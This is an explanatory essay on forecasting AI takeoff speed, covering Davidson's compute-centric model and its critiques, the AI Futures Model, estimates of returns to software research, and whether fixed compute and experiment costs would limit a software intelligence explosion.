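His text gives the 90th percentile for all tasks as about 11 years, not 12.5. The discrepancy is small compared with the spread of results, since even the simulated 10th and 90th percentiles differ by a factor of 15. Takeoff takes longer when he counts only research tasks because he starts measuring earlier, when AI can do 20% of research but less than 20% of other work.

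Davidson's own range is wider still because he adjusted the results for things the model cannot represent. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also generally lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for delays in using AI and for tedious work such as gathering data.

### Difficulty, speed and dates

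The simulation's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. Bio Anchors gave 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. In Davidson's central case, help from earlier AI systems brought the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brought it forward by about two.

Both dates reflect the data available when the forecasts were made. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training advanced AI had been doubling every 2.5 years, which is slower than most estimates. Spending on compute also grew faster than he and Cotra expected. With newer data, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The same source reports that *GATE* (2025), a later model that also covers investment across the economy, gives 2034 for full automation.

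If AI that can do everything is easier to build than Davidson thought, it will come sooner and takeoff will be faster. When he lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. Developers will also start to cross the gap while their largest runs use only a small share of the world's chips, so they can still increase that share quickly.

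With the requirement held fixed, the connection reverses, and a slower takeoff goes with earlier full automation. When the gap is wider, AI reaches the 20% level with less compute, and therefore sooner, so it has more time to speed up research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

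Developers may also be able to substitute inference compute for training compute. OpenAI found that having a model write 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under Davidson's central estimates, by the time anyone could train a human-level AI, there would be enough chips to run about 10 trillion of them. Using some of those chips to let a weaker AI think for longer could bring full automation forward by about five years.

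### Data, delays and new paradigms

In the Full Takeoff Model, more effective compute always produces more capable AI. Davidson listed several ways this could be wrong. He left out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, either of which could become scarce. He assumed that firms would use each new AI without delay, and that people whose tasks it took over would move immediately to the remaining tasks. He also assumed that, with enough compute, experts could have used the ideas of 2020 to build AI for every cognitive task. In the model, better ideas reduce the compute needed, but nobody has to discover a fundamentally different way to build AI.

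*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a critique from December 2023, disputes several of these assumptions. It warns that lawsuits could restrict the use of existing text, and that text written by AI could spoil future training data. It also argues that the methods of the time could not reason abstractly about new situations, so more compute would not be enough to automate jobs in which mistakes are dangerous. Some of its evidence is out of date, because language models have since become much better at formal logic and mathematics, which it lists as weaknesses. But some tasks may still need a new method, in which case more compute would not produce a steady rise from 20% to 100%.

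The critic also questions how well research can be divided among many workers. Davidson's default exponent was 0.7, so doubling the research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The critic lowered it to 0.1, so doubling the effort makes progress only 7% faster. Even this large change delayed full automation by only five years, from 2040 to 2045. One likely reason is that developers in the model keep buying more chips however slowly research advances.

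Data is the more serious omission for the speed of takeoff. If automated researchers can easily generate good data, takeoff could be faster than the model predicts. If they have to wait for people or the physical world to supply it, they could reach the 20% level on schedule and then slow down. Davidson accepted that accounting for data could make takeoff faster or slower.

### Harder tasks and earlier automation

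Another critic read the code of the Full Takeoff Model and found a result that makes little sense. If the hardest tasks become harder to automate, and the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same, the model automates the easiest tasks sooner.

This happens because the code calculates the requirement for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for all tasks (*T*) and the effective FLOP gap (*G*). With *u* = *G*^(1/7), the requirement is *T*/*u*⁴ for 50% of tasks, *T*/*u*⁷ for 20%, *T*/*u*^8.5 for 10% and *T*/*u*^9.5 for 5%. The next table compares the central case with one in which the last tasks are 1,000 times harder.

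| Share of tasks | *T* = 10³⁶, *G* = 10⁴ | *T* = 10³⁹, *G* = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

The compute required to automate 5% of tasks falls about twelvefold, although nothing about those tasks has changed. Investors in the model start spending more once AI can automate 6% of tasks. They now reach that point about two and a half years earlier, and the extra money speeds up everything that follows. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the requirements below 20% fixed, takeoff in the harder case lasted about 11 years instead of 8.6.

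Davidson, who commented on the critique before it was published, replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably close together below it too. That is a reasonable default without other evidence, but it doesn't help someone who has learned something about only the hardest tasks, such as that they need long training by trial and error. The formula also conflicts with Davidson's own view that the step from about 1% to 20% of tasks was at least roughly as large as the step from 20% to 100%. The code makes the whole step from 0% to 20% only half as large as the step from 20% to 100%. Correcting this moves the model's date for full automation about two years earlier.

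The critic also doubted that a slower takeoff goes with earlier full automation in the real world. A user of the model can widen the gap without changing any other input, but in reality whatever makes the gap wide might also make AI worse at replacing people in research, or too expensive to run for long on each problem. When the critic changed those inputs together, takeoff became slower and full automation came later. The relationship Davidson described therefore holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't affect progress in other ways.

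Another problem is that automation creates new kinds of work. Davidson suggested including any new tasks in the training requirement and assuming that unautomated tasks slow progress more. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on when full automation arrives, which is what the model is supposed to predict. These objections mean that the three-year median depends on guesses about how difficulty varies between tasks, as well as on measured trends in compute, but they do not show that takeoff will be slow.

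### From a FLOP threshold to time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a successor model in December 2025. It keeps the idea of effective compute, the feedback from automation to research, and the assumption that each improvement makes the next harder to find. It leaves out the automation of chip design and of the wider economy, so it covers only research on AI software.

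The largest change is in how the forecasters set the requirement. By 2025, they thought the measured performance of AI systems was better evidence than comparisons with the brain, though they think brain-based forecasts have done surprisingly well compared with others of their time. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. But neither date has arrived yet, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's first prediction, for 2010, was wrong.

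The forecasters use the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The forecasters relate past time horizons to effective compute and extrapolate the trend. They then guess what time horizon an AI would need to replace all of an AI developer's programmers, and use the trend to estimate the effective compute needed to train such an AI.

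The model then has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire programming staff.
2. AI automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which can do all the research on its own.
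3. AI improves itself with no need for human researchers. The main milestone is artificial superintelligence, which the forecasters define as AI that exceeds the best people at almost every cognitive task by twice as much as the best exceed the typical professional.

Faster coding helps less and less as a developer runs short of compute for experiments. After that, progress depends mostly on getting more out of each experiment, which is why research taste has its own stage. The forecasters ask whether better taste alone could accelerate progress, an outcome they call a taste-only singularity. In their median case, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the value of the AI's taste by 2^0.248, so taste doubles after about four doublings of compute. Over the same four doublings, the research needed for each further improvement grows faster, by a factor of about 2.4, so each doubling of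 research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before.

The median case is thus a slowdown, unless more compute or better coding makes up for it. But the uncertainty is large, and the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up the design and manufacture of chips. These figures are not comparable with Davidson's three years, because this takeoff starts later, when all coding is automated, and ends beyond human level.

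Forecasts from these models can change a great deal without much new evidence. The group's April 2025 model gave a median date of January 2027 for a superhuman coder when it assumed that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, while the new model gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help research before a superhuman coder exists. The forecasters had overlooked some of the diminishing returns, and a bug in the old code had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. About another year came from including compute for experiments, which the earlier model had left out.

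Forecasts based on time horizons also depend on a large guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that he did not know whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one month or of 100 years. It is also unclear how the trend will continue. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite, so the forecasters expect each doubling to come more easily than the last. With a purely exponential trend, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

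METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, shows how much depends on this choice. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing the one that controls how much easier each doubling becomes could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons. Its main equation is

rate of software progress = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β),

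where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and β how quickly improvements become harder to find. The term 1/(1 − *f*) is the same as Davidson's lower limit on the speed-up. Kwa considered compute more important than labour. If α is 0.2, which is within his range, automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only about 2.5.

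But compute also keeps growing, and Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He assumed AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, so reaching 99% takes about six and a half years from then. Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours, used educated guesses for most of its inputs, and left out research taste, which could make the last part of takeoff much faster. The model is a useful check on the date of automation, but it can't test the last two stages of the AI Futures Model.

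The AI Futures forecasters have since revised their dates twice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had published a new version of its measurements. It also defined the milestone more plainly, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also used evidence from revenue and uplift, which is how much faster developers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo had wanted a reliable trend in uplift from the start, because it measures the effect on research more directly than a time horizon does. He did not expect 2026 to bring much new evidence about takeoff, and thought that disagreements over how to model it mattered more than the value of any parameter.

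## Could better algorithms alone sustain an acceleration?

In the forecasts of takeoff speed, developers keep adding chips, so the forecasts combine the effects of better algorithms and more compute. To separate the two, suppose that AI systems do all of a developer's research and that its stock of chips never grows. An intelligence explosion under these conditions is called a software intelligence explosion. As in the hypothetical laboratory described earlier, the outcome depends on whether AI research labour grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

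### A model with fixed chips

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises.
- *L* is research labour.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
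- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by about 29%.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

With human researchers, *L* grows only when developers hire more people. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, hiring has to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so λ times the growth rate of *L* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. This ratio is *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

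Once AI systems do all the research, *L* depends on *A*. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the fixed stock of compute. Substituting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises with efficiency if λ > β, which is equivalent to *r* > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

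In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord derives the same equation but uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Here *r* always means λ/β, the returns to software research. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | *r* = λ/β | Exponent (Ord's *r*) | First five doublings, in years | Time for infinitely many doublings |
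|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52, 1.74 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81, 0.76 | About 15 years |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1, 0.81, 0.66, 0.54, 0.44 | About 5 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. In the second, each takes 7% less time, and the total time converges to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. In the third, each takes 19% less, and the total is about 5.3 years.

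The first two cases would be hard to tell apart at the start. After two years, efficiency would have risen about 3.7-fold in the first and 4.2-fold in the second. After five years, it would have risen 16-fold in the first, 59-fold in the second, and about 11,000-fold in the third.

### Why real limits come first

Mathematically, efficiency in the second and third cases becomes infinite at a definite date. Taken literally, the second case soon gives absurd results. By the time a doubling takes a day, there have been about 85 doublings, and efficiency has risen by a factor of 4 × 10²⁵. An AI researcher that at first needed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would then need one operation every 1,200 years.

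Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation could still describe part of the process well, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room. If the limit is many orders of magnitude away, the equation might hold only briefly, but efficiency could rise by a very large factor in that time.

He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a definite date. If d*A*/d*t* equals *A* log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. In Jones's equation, acceleration implies infinity at a definite date only because the equation uses a fixed power of *A*. We can't tell from history which formula would hold far beyond today's efficiency, so the predicted date of infinity is the least trustworthy part of the model.

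In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) models how an acceleration ends. He compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the first effect is stronger, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But if an approach can improve AI only by a limited amount, progress gets harder without bound as researchers exhaust it, and the acceleration must end. A new architecture could then start another acceleration.

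In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress but does not affect whether it sustains itself. Similarly, δ and *C* in Jones's equation affect how long the first doubling takes but not whether later doublings are shorter. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Estimating *r* from past research

*r* can be estimated from human research, before AI takes over, because it compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, relies mainly on 2024 estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for Epoch AI. For computer vision, the three researchers measured efficiency by the compute needed to train a network to a given accuracy, and research input by the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled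 about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. Their median estimate of *r* was 1.4, which implies that cumulative research input doubled roughly every 13 months.

They also studied four other kinds of algorithm. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) lists a later estimate for language models by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
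|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 (95%, calculated by Tadepalli) |
| Learning from limited data by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Programs that solve 3SAT and similar problems | 3.5 | |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 | |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include values below 1. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution.

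All these estimates depend on an uncertain measure of research input. A count of researchers doesn't show whether the average researcher became better or worse, or how many worked on efficiency.

The vision estimate also measures the compute needed to train a network, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. If better algorithms let a network half the size match an old one, then by Chinchilla's rule it also needs only half the data. Training then takes a quarter of the compute, but running the network still takes half. This could reduce *r* by as much as half.

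Eth and Davidson think other omissions make the historical estimates too low. Better scaffolds and further training add to the gains from better basic algorithms and might double *r*. Improvements that let AI do new things, or do things better, might double it again. Based on these considerations, their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4.

That guess is still based on a period when compute grew rapidly. Researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and could look for algorithms that worked only at scales nobody had tried. With fixed chips, they would have neither advantage. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to about 0.5 to 2, which is centered on 1 in proportional terms.

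They nevertheless considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". The estimates support treating it as a serious possibility, but don't show that it is more likely than not. Both the increases for omitted gains and the reduction for fixed chips are guesses, and either could move *r* across 1.

Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because automation adds so much labour at the start. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7. If there is no duplicated effort, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in under a year. They offer a rough comparison with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including more chips. If *r* is instead 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6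 and 4.8 days.

Duplicated effort makes both the slowdown and the acceleration more gradual. With *r* still at 3 but λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last instead of 63%. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ.

### How fast and how large?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) extend this model to estimate the size of an explosion. They begin with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then simulate progress on a fixed stock of chips.

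Their model differs from the basic one in two ways. First, research input depends on both labour and experimental compute, in the form *L*^α *C*^(1 − α), so extra labour helps less and *r* becomes λα/β. Their central value for α is 0.5, though how easily labour can replace experimental compute is disputed. Second, efficiency has a ceiling. Each doubling of efficiency lowers *r* by a fixed amount, which they choose so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

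They ran a Monte Carlo analysis with these inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Initial value of *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The immediate speed-up is far less than 900-fold because of duplicated effort and limited compute. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Together these give a 15-fold speed-up. Five AI researchers considered the same scenario, and their answers imply a 10-fold speed-up when they estimated the whole effect at once and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated its parts separately. Davidson and Houlden chose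 a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

Their median for *r* also starts from the vision estimate, which they then adjusted five times:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Scaffolds, prompting and post-training add further gains | 4 |
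| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger scales of hardware with new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final value depends more on these adjustments than on the original measurement. The same procedure gives about 0.6 without the first adjustment and about 2.1 without the one for a fixed scale of hardware. The hardware adjustment is based on the difference between two estimates of how quickly vision algorithms improved. One has a doubling every 9 months, and the other, which OpenAI made at a fixed level of performance, has a doubling every 16 months. The wide range for *r* reflects this uncertainty better than the median does.

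The ceiling is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the earlier figure for the computation a brain does in 30 years. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that AI training is two to six orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

They then estimate how much more efficiently AI could learn than humans do. People don't live long enough to see much data, spend only part of their lives studying what their work requires, and often learn from poor explanations. Brains also send signals slowly across physical distances and can't copy what one part has learned into another. Multiplying the possible gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and they cut the upper figure to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They admit that gains of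 this size would be much larger than any in the historical record.

The simulation gives these probabilities:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth of progress means what compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software provided half of it, so three years' worth of total progress with compute held fixed requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, they note that GPT-2 and ChatGPT were about three years apart. They conclude that AI progress over one year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a very different kind of AI.

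These are not probabilities that progress will keep accelerating. With every input at its median, their formulas give a first doubling in about 11 days. A doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies, and they assume that such doublings have recently taken three months. The doubling time falls only to about 10 days, then starts to rise once *r* drops below 1. Three years' worth of progress takes about ten months. Nearly all the extra speed in this run comes from the initial jump in labour, and very little from AI making itself better at research.

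The largest results need more than that jump. Davidson and Houlden think that for ten years of progress to happen in one, the ceiling must usually be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and *r* must stay favourable until software is close to it. Nobody knows how *r* changes on the way to a ceiling, so returns might fall much sooner than in the model or hold up until near the end.

Starting the model with fully automated research also leaves out the gains that less capable AI would make first. A variant where AI's contribution builds up over five years starts with a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling, because fewer of the improvements have been made at that point. It gives a 59% chance of at least three years' worth of progress in one year and a 32% chance of at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in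 the exact numbers.

### More labour or more intelligence?

In the basic model, AI researchers become cheaper to run, but each remains as good as a human researcher. Ord therefore says such models describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than becoming cheaper to run.

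Davidson and Houlden try to account for greater intelligence by treating it as extra copies. If a better model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would, they count it as a doubling of copies. This simplifies the mathematics but assumes that quantity can always make up for quality. Tadepalli illustrates the problem by noting that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

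To avoid this assumption, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of inference compute does on those tasks. As in Davidson's model, extra work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another.

Suppose first that only efficiency improves. The developer can run ever more AI researchers, but people still have to do the remaining tasks. If *H* is the number of human researchers, α is now the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total research capacity can never exceed

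*H* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity about 6-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Davidson's earlier limit of 1/(1 − *f*)³ has the same form. These large gains happen only once. If the share of tasks left to people doesn't shrink fast enough, progress eventually slows because new ideas get harder to find.

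If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a shortage of AI labour limits the acceleration. A developer with 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 100,000 more can't exceed the capacity of 101,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Efficiency gains raise this limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers, much as population growth increases the supply of human researchers.

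A software intelligence explosion in Tadepalli's model needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. He writes the conditions as two returns, both of which must exceed 1:

- The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This is *r* applied to the cost of running AI.
- The capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

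The smaller of the two rates determines whether progress accelerates in the long run, no matter how high the other is.

Tadepalli then estimated from recent data that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the number of staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons instead, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range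 of 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which he considers more reliable. If AI quickly becomes capable of new research tasks but only slowly becomes cheaper to run, it will run short of labour.

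The result for capability rests on little evidence about long tasks. Tadepalli used only 15 METR tasks, each of which took people more than four hours, to estimate how work is spread across task lengths. Using all tasks longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research.

The estimated returns for efficiency depend heavily on whose research counts as input. Tadepalli used the growth of leading companies, but he also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure, the same efficiency growth gives returns of more than 4. The lower growth rate would be more appropriate if leading companies depend heavily on ideas from elsewhere. In Burtsev's model, which allows for such exchanges, a group of developers that share improvements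 can sustain an acceleration even if none of them could alone.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, though their share can become very small. If AI took over the last of these tasks, the limit set by human labour would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in the basic model. He also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as more efficient at that task, so his model can't represent discoveries that no number of human-level researchers would make. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for testing their ideas.

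## Would limited compute and slow experiments stop the acceleration?

Training code does not show what a network will learn, so an AI has to test any idea it has for a better training method. With a fixed number of chips, automated researchers could therefore produce ideas much faster than they could test them. Experiments also take time, and extra chips can shorten them only up to a point.

### What developers spend on experiments

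Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI had spread the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which raises the research figure to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that about $500 million of this, or 9.6%, paid for final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that models write), basic research and other work.

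The exact share is uncertain. For the final run of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Those ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, so this run alone could have taken 3% to 24% of the $5 billion. The estimate is also in dollars, and experiments probably account for less of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips do less work per hour in experiments than in a final run, as jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs.

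Still, the pattern at OpenAI also appears at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also assign a large share of compute to experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* allocates 35% of the leading developer's compute to experiments and only 5–10% to running the AI systems that do the research.

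These budgets show that experiments are valuable to developers whose researchers are mostly human, but not how much more a far larger research staff could learn from the same chips.

### A ceiling on research

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*wK*^ρ + (1 − *w*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is research output, measured here as the pace of software progress. Today's pace is 1.
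- *K* is experimental compute, also relative to today.
- *L* is research labour relative to today, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters compared with labour.
- ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, which happens when ρ is negative.

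Suppose the weights are equal and *K* stays at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so even unlimited labour can't raise *Y* above (1/2)^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, at ρ = −0.4 and 2^5, or 32, at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^*w* *L*^(1 − *w*), the form that Davidson and Houlden used, which has no ceiling.

| Research labour | Pace at ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | Pace at ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | Pace at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
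|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

A ceiling would eventually end the acceleration, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same. Five doublings cut it by a factor of 5.7, which cancels the largest speedup that unlimited labour can provide at ρ = −0.4. Algorithms would then be 32 times as efficient but improving no faster than before automation. At ρ = −0.2, this takes ten doublings, which make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient.

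A laboratory could raise the ceiling by moving chips from running AI researchers to testing their ideas, but only once. If half of its chips had been running researchers, moving nearly all of those to experiments would at most double the ceiling.

Fixed compute makes an explosion harder even at ρ = 0, because a 1% increase in labour raises research output by only (1 − *w*)%, where *w* is the weight on compute. The returns to software research, *r*, therefore have to exceed 1/(1 − *w*) instead of 1. If compute and labour have equal weights, the threshold is 2. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's 2024 spending that *w* is about two thirds, which makes the threshold about 3. Their highest central estimate of *r* is 1.9.

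### Do estimates from factories apply to AI research?

Epoch AI argued that compute and labour are probably complements, in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI wrote that this would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

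Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought reply, doubts that these figures apply to an intelligence explosion. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies by only a factor of two or so. An explosion would raise research labour by several orders of magnitude while compute stayed the same, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of improving them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. This is only the opinion of eight people, but it is above the ceiling of 5.7 times that applies even with unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4. If they are even roughly right, that ceiling is too low for AI research.

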